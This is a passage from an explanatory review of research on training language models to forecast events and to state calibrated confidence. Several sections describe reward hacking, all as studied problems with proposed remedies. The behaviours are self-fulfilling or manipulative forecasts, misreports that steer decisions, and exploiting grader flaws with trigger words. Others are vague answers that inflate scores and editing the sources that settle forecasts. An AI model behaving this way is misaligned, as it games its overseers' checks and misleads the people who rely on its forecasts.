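| AlphaBet (Ye and colleagues) | 106 billion | 1,028 events on 3,965 event dates | The model's own searches of a dated archive |

AlphaBet has a model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome is settled, nearly four on average. On each date, the model can search a news archive up to that date, read whole articles and run calculations in Python. It then gives a probability for every possible outcome and receives the negative Brier score as its reward. The training algorithm compares the rewards from 16 attempts at the same question on the same date, without dividing the differences by the spread of the rewards. All the training events took place after the base model's release, so the model couldn't have memorised their outcomes.

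On 230 later events, most with several possible outcomes, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.626 after, on the 0-to-2 scale. The original model was only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability, which would have scored 0.771. The trained model about matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 with the same tools, but was still well behind Polymarket. On a typical question (by geometric mean), it gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that Polymarket did, up from about half before training.

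Using several dates per event helped, as a version trained on the same events with only one date each scored 0.668. The additional dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, improving the score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. However, all of a question's forecasts depend on the same result, so AlphaBet still learned from only 1,028 outcomes.

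Human forecasters in the tournaments improved by revising earlier estimates, but AlphaBet did slightly better when it started afresh on each date than when it kept a notebook and scored 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaBet was rewarded for each forecast but not for the earlier notes that had helped with it.

### Better evidence or better probabilities?

A forecast can be poor because the model missed important articles or because it drew the wrong probability from the ones it found. Ye and colleagues compare the model with an ideal forecaster who knows the whole archive, and prove that the model's extra expected loss is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap.

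For example, suppose the articles a model found justify a forecast of 70%, but the whole archive would have justified 80% half the time and 60% the other half. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the missing articles worsen the model's score by 0.1² = 0.01 on average. If it then forecasts 90% instead of 70%, its score worsens by another 0.2² = 0.04 on average.

To measure the two effects, the researchers saved the articles that the original and trained models had found. They then gave each set to several models that couldn't search for more. The table shows the resulting Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

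| Model making the forecast | Original model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

AlphaBet's articles improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the original model by about 0.06. Roughly four fifths of the total gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Some of that improvement didn't depend on evidence, since AlphaBet also beat the original model when neither had articles. In that test, the original model scored worse than it would have by giving every outcome the same probability.

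The search may have improved less because the reward comes only after dozens of steps, or because the original model already searched well. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start with evidence gathered in advance, as Mantic did, and train the model only to forecast.

### Learning from events as they happen

FutureWorld avoids most problems with dated evidence by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, it gives the model a batch of questions that should settle the next day. The model searches the live web and gives a probability, and the system stores everything the model did. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and ECE generally improved for all three small models that Han and colleagues trained.

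The live approach also has drawbacks. On average, the system couldn't find an outcome in time for 35.65% of the questions, and it discarded them. Some of those events had been postponed or cancelled, so discarding them could make a model too confident that things will happen on schedule. The model could also earn a good reward by copying betting odds it found in its searches, but that wouldn't help on questions without a market. Because every question had to settle within a day, the training gave no practice with long-range forecasts. A dated archive can supply a year-long question and its outcome immediately, provided the evidence doesn't reveal the outcome.

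### Calibration on ordinary questions

Chandak and colleagues tested whether training a model to forecast real-world events also improves its calibration on questions that already have answers. Their model, OpenForecaster, gives one answer to each question and a probability that the answer is right. Its reward is RLCR's reward plus an extra point for a correct answer, which has the same effect as halving the weight of RLCR's Brier term. They found that rewarding correctness alone harmed calibration, while using RLCR's reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. The extra point strengthens RLCR's weak incentive to answer correctly when confidence is low.

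After training, the model was better calibrated on several ordinary benchmarks, including SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which use harder exam questions. An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also reported fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA. These results are encouraging because developers can keep producing new questions from the news, whereas a model may already have memorised the answers to older exam questions.

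RLCR training on multi-paragraph questions also roughly halved calibration error on unfamiliar question sets, so the result doesn't show that training on events works better than training on other questions. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model with the same reward, one on events and one on ordinary questions, and compare them on a third kind of question.

It is also uncertain whether training on one kind of event question improves forecasts on other kinds. FutureWorld's models trained only on yes-or-no questions, yet they improved on a daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. But when Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark and worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own benchmark. The model had trained with articles chosen in advance, and when the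 trained model had to search for itself, it used its tools less than the original model did.

The scoring also put OpenForecaster at a disadvantage, because it gives a probability for only one answer and the researchers divided the rest equally among the other options. If a model gives 40% to one of eight candidates, each of the others gets about 8.6%, even if the model would have given one of them a much higher probability than the rest. A developer whose users need probabilities for every option should train the model to give all of them.

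## When the forecaster can influence the outcome or the grader

In the projects described so far, the forecasts couldn't affect the events, because the events were already over or nobody acted on the forecasts. A model's forecasts can affect events once many people consult it. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A model can also raise its score without affecting any event if the program that grades its answers makes mistakes.

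### When a false forecast scores best

Suppose donors prefer to back a fundraising campaign that looks likely to succeed. If a widely read model reports a probability r that the campaign will reach its target, the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6r.

| Report | True chance after the report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
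| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A report of 50% is the only one that equals the true chance once the report has influenced the outcome, and it has the worst (highest) expected score. The expected Brier score is still (r − q)² + q(1 − q), where r is the report and q is the true chance, but the report now changes q and so affects both terms. Reporting 100% instead of 50% raises the first term from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the second from 0.25 to 0.16. Reporting 0% scores just as well, so the scoring rule gives the model no incentive to favor a successful campaign over a failed one.

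The log score reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The forecaster scores best by reporting about 16% or 84% when the true chances are about 30% or 70%.

Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* showed that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world through such forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report that matches the probability it produces a fixed point. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, they prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where another report scores better than the only fixed point. If a forecast's influence varies smoothly and at random from case to case, the best report is almost never a fixed point, excluding reports at the ends of the scale.

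How far the best report strays from the truth depends on the forecast's influence. Let k be the change in the true chance per unit of change in the report, which is 0.6 for the campaign. If the best report under the Brier score lies strictly between 0 and 100%, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

r − q = k × (r − ½)

For example, if k = 0.2 and the fixed point is 70%, the best report is 77%, even though the true chance is then 71%. The error can't exceed half the largest value of k. If k is constant and above ½, as it is for the campaign, the best report is always 0% or 100%.

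Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

Sometimes several reports would be accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Under the paper's formula, an accurate report of 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). Reporting 100% makes a run 95% likely and has an expected score of 0.05, the best available. A model that optimised its expected score would therefore report 100% and probably cause a run.

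Designers can't easily avoid this error by choosing another rule. For yes-or-no events, some proper rules can make it as small as designers like. Under a rule whose curve of honest scores was e^(60r), the campaign's forecaster would score best by reporting 52.5% when the true chance is 51.5%. But a small misreport would then lower the expected score about 22,000 times as much at 67% as at 50%, so a model would have little incentive to be accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with very small errors has this fault, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

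### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Whether a model learns to use its influence depends on the training algorithm. One kind of algorithm treats the outcome as fixed and adjusts the report towards it. If the model reports 80% for the campaign, the true chance is 68%, so training lowers the report towards 68%. When the model reports 68%, the true chance is 61%, and the process continues until the report and the true chance both reach 50%. ConfTuner's loss works this way because it scores every possible confidence against the same outcome.

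Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can teach a model to use its influence on the outcome. If each sampled report is published and produces its own outcome, reports near 0 and 100% will score higher, so the model will learn to make them. GRPO would largely avoid this if the developer published only one forecast from each group and scored the whole group against the result. Publishing that forecast would make the event more predictable for the rest of the group too, so subtracting the group's average score would cancel most of the gain.

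Ignoring influence makes the forecasts accurate, but their effects can still be bad. In the bank example, training that starts with a forecast below 60% ends at 10%, while training that starts with one above 60% ends at 90%.

Training on past events also removes the incentive to influence outcomes, since no forecast can change the past. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model trained on historical data might still try to influence events once it knows it can. A developer who releases several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best live scores may also favour a version that makes events more predictable, even if the training algorithm did not account for the model's influence on events.

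### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a more cautious design for a system that only answers questions. Most of the time, people read the answer and the system receives a reward of zero, whatever happens. Occasionally, the system hides its answer from everyone, and a program scores it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. An answer can earn a reward only if nobody has read it, so the system gains nothing by manipulating readers.

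If the campaign would have a 40% chance without any published forecast, the best report is 40%. Once people read that report, the chance becomes 44%. The design therefore rewards an honest forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published, and the difference between that and what actually happens matters more as the forecast's influence grows. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

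The design assumes that nobody can manipulate the scoring program and that people will still learn the outcome when the system hides its answer. A forecast about a medical treatment, for example, can be scored only if someone tries the treatment without seeing the forecast. The design also requires that people not ask a second system the same question after the first hides its answer, because the first would then be predicting an outcome influenced by the second system's answer. Training is also slow because only hidden answers are scored. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, a hundred questions yield one scored forecast.

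*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People can read the real answers, but the forecasts are only as good as that model. A simpler option, where possible, is to make the decision before reading the forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that proper scoring keeps its guarantee in that case, provided the forecaster has no other stake in the result. A hospital could store a model's forecast, choose the treatment without reading it, and score it later.

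### Forecasters who compete over a decision

People often want a forecast because they have to make a decision, and they can then ask for a separate forecast for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. If a forecast of many cases always brings restrictions that prevent them, and a forecast of few cases always leads to an outbreak, any single forecast will be wrong. But the forecaster can still correctly predict many cases without restrictions and few cases with them.

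Forecasting each option separately creates a new incentive to lie, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. Suppose a company must choose between two suppliers. The first has a 50% chance of delivering on time and the second has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses the first, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first supplier has only a 20% chance, the company chooses the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the company never tries the first supplier.

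Hudson solves this by having two forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the other's, as in Metaculus's peer scores, and the company believes the more optimistic forecast for each option. If one forecaster falsely gives the first supplier 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the company still chooses the first supplier, and the liar's expected score is worse by 0.09. If both lie, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. A forecaster no longer benefits from steering the company to a more predictable supplier, because that improves both scores equally. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring makes honesty about the chosen option the best policy and leads to the best choice.

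The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same things. A forecaster that knew more than its rival about the second supplier could gain by steering the company there, where its advantage would be largest. Hudson leaves the theory of unequal knowledge to later work.

The experiments were encouraging but very simple. Small neural networks predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated user chose one action. Hudson deliberately let training account for how the forecasts affected the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Both kept improving with zero-sum scoring, which also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

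A forecaster can mislead even with accurate probabilities, by choosing which outcomes to mention. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The old system has a 30% chance of failing and the new one 25%, but most of the old system's failures would be minor and most of the new one's major, so the company should keep the old one. A forecaster who reported only the overall chances of failure would lead it to switch. The researchers prove that no score for a single forecaster can reliably elicit the simplest description that contains everything relevant to the decision. Their solution is to let a second forecaster split the first one's categories. If the split changes the decision, the second forecaster gains and the first loses.

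One experiment tested the approach on images of digits, where models revealed a few pixels to a judge. Another tested it on computer code, where models chose a small set of tests that let a weaker judge tell which of two programs was better. These tasks are closer to practical use than Hudson's first experiments, but neither involves forecasting events that people can influence.

### Removing the reward for predictable outcomes

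Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee accurate forecasts when forecasts may influence outcomes in any way at all. Their alternative is to estimate the term q(1 − q) and subtract it from the Brier score, so that only the error (r − q)² remains. This takes at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. With n outcomes, of which a share s are "yes", the estimate of the squared error is

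(s − r)² − s(1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)

With the correction, the campaign's expected penalty is 0.04 for reporting 100% and zero for reporting 50%, so the accurate report scores better. The correction could work for a traffic app that gives the same forecast on many similar days, but nobody could calculate it for an election, which happens only once.

None of these remedies works if the model also gains from how people respond to its forecast. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a forecaster who receives a proper score but also gains from the response to the report, such as approval of a plan. If higher reports never make approval less likely, the forecaster never understates. Suppose a person approves any plan to which the model gives at least a 90% chance of success, and approval brings the model an extra reward of 0.05. If the model's actual estimate is 70%, reporting 90% worsens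 its expected Brier score by only 0.04, so it earns more by overstating. A developer who rewards a model for completing tasks as well as for calibration may create this incentive by accident.

### Suspected tampering in betting markets

People who bet on events can profit by changing the event or the source that settles the bet. In April 2026, a sudden temperature jump at a Paris airport's weather station coincided with winning bets on Polymarket. NPR (2026) reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause and that a trader then deleted their account. People on online forums suggested that someone had used a lighter or a hairdryer. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the contracts drew about $1.4 million in bets. The French weather service inspected the station and reported suspected tampering to the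 airport police. The authorities were still investigating at the time, and tampering had not been proven.

Intent can be even harder to establish when someone spreads false information. Fake polls before the 2026 midterm elections caused concern, but Allyn (2026) reported in *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* that the stunt may not have been an effort to rig the markets. False polls, like the one about Senator Stabenow in 2017, also mainly move prices, whereas heating a thermometer changes the recorded outcome.

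An AI model that can edit web pages could likewise alter the page that a program uses to settle the model's forecasts. Developers can reduce this risk by settling each question with several independent sources that the model can't edit. In Paris, the odd reading stood out when compared with another sensor's.

### What grading errors do to stated confidence

A model that answers questions receives its score from a grader, which may be a program that compares the answer with a reference or a second model. If the grader makes mistakes, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating the probability that the grader will approve its answer. For an answer with a chance p of being right, that probability is

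p × (1 − share of right answers rejected) + (1 − p) × share of wrong answers accepted

Graders' measured error rates can be high. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of graders used in training. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked factual answers by hand and found that exact matching had rejected 42% of the right ones. The table shows the confidence that would earn the best expected score with each grader if its errors were random.

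| True chance of being right | Rule-based program | Model grader | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 39% | 6% |
| 50% | 45% | 59% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 79% | 52% |

A model trained with the exact matcher would learn to be badly underconfident. One trained with the model grader would learn to be overconfident in its weak answers and underconfident in its strong ones. A developer who then checked calibration with the same grader would not detect the miscalibration.

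*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a similar shift in a classifier, a model that chooses among fixed options, when some of its training labels were deliberately made wrong. With clean labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong at random, confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy, and with 40% wrong it was 24.3 points below. Expected calibration error hardly changed at the 10% level, from 7.0% to 6.4%, so it did not reflect the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence. There was only one run at each level, and the wrong labels also affected a later adjustment of the confidence, so how much of the shift came from training itself is unclear from this experiment.

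Grading errors can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that exact matching had marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell". Another reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the model's correct answer of eight was marked wrong. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by three or four points and substantially improved apparent calibration.

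Feng and colleagues examined what happens when a developer adjusts a model's confidence. On 141 answers, the adjusted confidence had a Brier score 0.239 better than the original when answers were graded by exact matching, but 0.103 worse when they were graded by human judgment. With the adjusted confidence, a program that showed only answers with at least 80% confidence would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100, and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat with new questions had a result in the same direction, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

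### Errors that a model can exploit

Random grading errors mostly slow training down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72.0% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 75.9% without errors. A grading error that the model can trigger at will is much more dangerous, even if it is rare at first. When a grader wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another model learned to write little except "Thought Process:" because its grader tended to approve answers that began that way.

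Those experiments didn't train stated confidence, but adding a confidence term to the reward wouldn't have prevented the exploit. Under RLCR, a model that writes a phrase the grader always approves and claims 100% confidence earns the maximum reward of 1, because its accuracy and calibration are both perfect when measured against the grader's verdicts.

Loose wording also lets a model raise its reward by answering vaguely. If a question asks when a treaty took effect and the grader accepts "in the twentieth century", a model can give that answer with 99% confidence and expect an RLCR reward of 0.98. Naming the exact year with a 60% chance of being right would give an expected reward of only 0.36. The question should state how precise the answer must be. For a forecast, it should also give the deadline and the source that will be used to resolve it.

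Graders need protection from being influenced by the answers they judge. Reward models give higher scores to confident wording, so a developer should remove the stated confidence before grading. Feng and colleagues' grader also looks up evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. Its average error rate on new answers was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of eight alternatives. However, it accepted 7.3% of wrong answers, while one of the alternatives accepted 2.7%. If a developer uses the grader for training, the model may learn to produce the wrong answers it accepts.

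A strict grader is harder to exploit, but it has drawbacks. The one in *Abstain-R1* (2026) accepted very few wrong answers and rejected many that a stronger model marked correct. Rewards were therefore rare, and the researchers first had to train the model on examples. Strict grading also lowers the confidence that earns the best score, as the table shows.

If the errors are random, a developer can correct for them using a sample of answers that people have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for accuracy:

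true accuracy = (share approved − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

If the model grader in the table approved 60% of answers, the corrected accuracy would be (0.60 − 0.336) ÷ (0.838 − 0.336), or about 53%. The same calculation turns a learned confidence of 79% back into a 90% chance of being right.

This correction fails once a model has learned to trigger the grader's errors. Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests, because they can share the same errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. A grader's error rate can also change as the model it grades improves. One grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. People therefore need to check new samples throughout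 training, especially answers that the grader approved and the model gave with high confidence.

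## Scoring prose and questions that cannot be settled

A proper scoring rule needs a stated probability and a known outcome. Much of what people ask of a language model provides neither. A biography makes dozens of claims in ordinary prose, usually without giving probabilities. A forecast of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century can't be scored in time to help the people planning for them.

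### Odds in words

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

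If no attack came, a reader who took the phrase to mean 20% would have a Brier score of 0.04, and one who took it to mean 80% would have 0.64. The sentence itself cannot be scored, and the people who wrote it could claim afterwards to have been right whether or not an attack came. Forecasters in tournaments give numbers so that nobody can reinterpret a forecast after the event.

Kent and a colleague tried to give a few phrases fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence justified. They then started from the odds instead and used only five levels between certainty and impossibility.

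| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

A developer could give a model a table like this, but this one has no phrase for a 15% chance, and Kent's experience with it is discouraging. Some colleagues ignored it or laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Synonyms kept appearing. Even Kent lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% in the table, but elsewhere explains it as about 25%. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

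Readers also infer confidence from sentences that contain no such phrase. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, people relied on a model's plain statements about as often as on its emphatic ones. A score for prose therefore has to account for what readers conclude from it.

### Rewarding a text by its reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score the reader's forecast instead of the model's phrases. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who rely on its text make calibrated forecasts. Their training works as follows:

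1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and have another model turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model in training writes the paragraph, including any expressions of doubt.
3. A reader sees the paragraph and the original question, and gives a probability for each possible answer.
4. The model's reward is the log score of that forecast.

The reward is −0.51 if the paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on the right answer, and −3.00 if it leads the reader to put only 5% on it. The model may write "60%" or "I'm fairly sure", but "fairly sure" gets a good reward only if readers take it to mean roughly the right probability.

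Having people read every paragraph would be slow, so the researchers trained two models to do it. One lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and the other gives each answer a probability. These probabilities need not add up to 100%, and the log score depends only on the one given to the right answer, so a paragraph could score higher by making the second model raise all its probabilities. Doubling them would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. The researchers therefore subtract the difference between the total and 100%, multiplied by a number greater than 1. Doubling probabilities that add up to 100% then brings a penalty of more than 1, which outweighs the gain.

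The researchers also had to give the model some training in expressing doubt before reinforcement learning could improve how it did so. They sampled many paragraphs for each request and had a stronger model summarise them, stating each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the summary would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as a slim possibility. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on these summaries and then applied the reward.

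Both human and simulated readers of the resulting text were much better calibrated than readers of text from a version trained only to be correct, and they were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, this also held for science and biomedical questions, which the training had not covered. Calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had far more knowledge. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply to people who depend on the model. The experiment didn't test how well people combine the text with other evidence.

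### Confidence for each claim

A developer can instead have the model attach a number to each part of its answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with documents and gives it a factuality score f between 0 and 1, since a sentence can be partly true. For a stated confidence c, also converted to a number between 0 and 1, the reward is based on

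f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

This is highest when c equals f. The table compares the trained Llama-3-8B with the original model and with LUQ, an earlier method that samples several answers and measures how well they agree. The last number in each cell is the rank correlation between confidence and factuality.

| Method | Topics from chatbot conversations: Brier / calibration error / correlation | Biographies: Brier / calibration error / correlation |
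|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.108 / 0.060 / 0.09 | 0.209 / 0.241 / 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.145 / 0.215 / 0.57 | 0.200 / 0.295 / 0.64 |
| LoVeC, trained with GRPO | 0.060 / 0.082 / 0.63 | 0.101 / 0.111 / 0.69 |

On the first set, the original model had the lowest calibration error, but its confidence was almost useless for telling which sentences were true. Training fixed that, and the improvement carried over to biographies, which were not in the training data. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it writes each answer only once.

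A false sentence with a confidence of 0 scores as well as a true one with full confidence, as it would under any scoring rule used alone. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informativeness and format, and report that answers stayed as long and as factual as before.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have the model break its answer into single claims and state a confidence for each. A program can then drop claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold before the user sees the answer. They first tried a joint reward that gave each claim 1 point if it was correct, plus 1 minus its Brier score, minus a fixed penalty. With this reward, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9.

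The formula put only weak pressure on the model to state its confidence honestly. At a confidence of 0.99, a right claim earns 1.98 points more than a wrong one, but stating 0.99 for a claim with an 84% chance of being right lowers the expected score by only about 0.02. GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in how many are right outweigh differences in calibration. The formula also rewards padding. With the penalty of 0.6 per claim used in the main experiments, a claim with a chance p of being right adds 0.4 + p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly. Even a claim the model knows to be false adds 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of zero.

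Liu and Wang therefore trained the two skills separately. They first had another model correct the confidences in the model's answers without changing the claims, and trained the original model to prefer the corrected versions. They then rewarded correct claims, excluding the confidence statements from the update. This reward has no Brier term, so with a charge of 0.6, a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, a set of factual requests.

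| Training | Claims that were correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Separate training | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

With separate training, the model was modestly better at telling right claims from wrong ones. On biographies, the training raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% for the untrained model to 65.9%, but expected calibration error (ECE) worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. Calibration may have worsened because the corrected confidences were high for supported claims and near zero for unsupported ones. Training on them teaches the model to match each outcome, whereas a proper scoring rule would reward the probability it could justify beforehand.

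### Claims too vague to be wrong

A model can also improve both its accuracy and its calibration by making vaguer claims. When asked about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, Band and colleagues' model described it as certain that he had had "a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars". Few readers could dispute that claim or learn much from it. The researchers were surprised that, even before reinforcement learning, their model's biographies were more accurate than those of the model trained for correctness. They attributed this to a larger share of imprecise but true claims.

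Rewards for factual accuracy have produced the same behaviour without any confidence term. A model that makes one true claim has perfect precision, while one that gets 45 out of 50 right scores only 90%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that training on precision alone made answers much shorter. Rewarding detail let models score well by adding true facts that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

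Their eventual reward has three parts. If an answer makes T claims, of which F are supported, it earns

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The weights λ and μ set the value of detail and relevance. Over six question sets, this reward raised precision by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of correct facts by 23%. Detail and accuracy are hard to balance, though. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to give brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding them for the number of claims made them wordier but produced the lowest accuracy of the options tested.

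Independent tests have also been less favourable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues', and found no significant overall gain on a common benchmark. With Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, though that run used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence about the full method. The measurement problem affects all five methods. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

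Scoring a reader's forecast removes much of the reward for vagueness. Suppose a reader wants to know which of four teams employed an engineer, and the model assigns a 60% probability to one of them.

| What the text says | Reader's forecast | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| He worked for a leading team | 25% for each | −1.39 |
| Probably this team, about 60% | 60%, and 13.3% for each of the others | −1.11 |
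| Certainly this team | 97%, and 1% for each of the others | −1.86 |

The vague sentence is true but tells the reader nothing new, and the honest estimate scores best. However, this scoring discourages vagueness only on the questions the reader is asked, so the rest of the paragraph can still be uninformative. A developer should therefore draw several questions for each text from the things users want to know, and hide them from the model while it writes. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) takes a more direct approach and gives credit to each part of an answer only if it is both correct and necessary, according to a list of what a good answer should contain.

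### Predicting other forecasters

All these methods need someone who can check the facts. For questions that won't be resolved in time to score forecasts, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose using other people's judgment in place of the outcome in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to work hard and judge well, your best estimate of the truth is also your best guess at their median.

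People rewarded for agreeing with each other may be lazy. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all answer zero, all quote 100 million after a quick search, or all arrive at 500 million after serious work. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that including one participant known to be conscientious rules out the first two outcomes, because the others then have to do the work to match that person's answer.

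To test the method, the researchers needed questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be told that prizes would depend on their accuracy, on their closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or on chance. The table shows the typical error on a standardised scale.

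| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Prizes by chance | −0.34 |
| Prizes for closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| 17 superforecasters, with prizes for accuracy | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy directly. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which added up the squared distances between the outcome and five points of each person's probability distribution. But that measure penalised people for honestly giving a wide range.

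The researchers then asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to estimate American Covid-19 deaths under 13 policies and under no new policy. The teams ranked the policies very similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. They estimated that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together would reduce deaths the most, by more than 40,000. Nobody can know whether this estimate was right. Of 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs.

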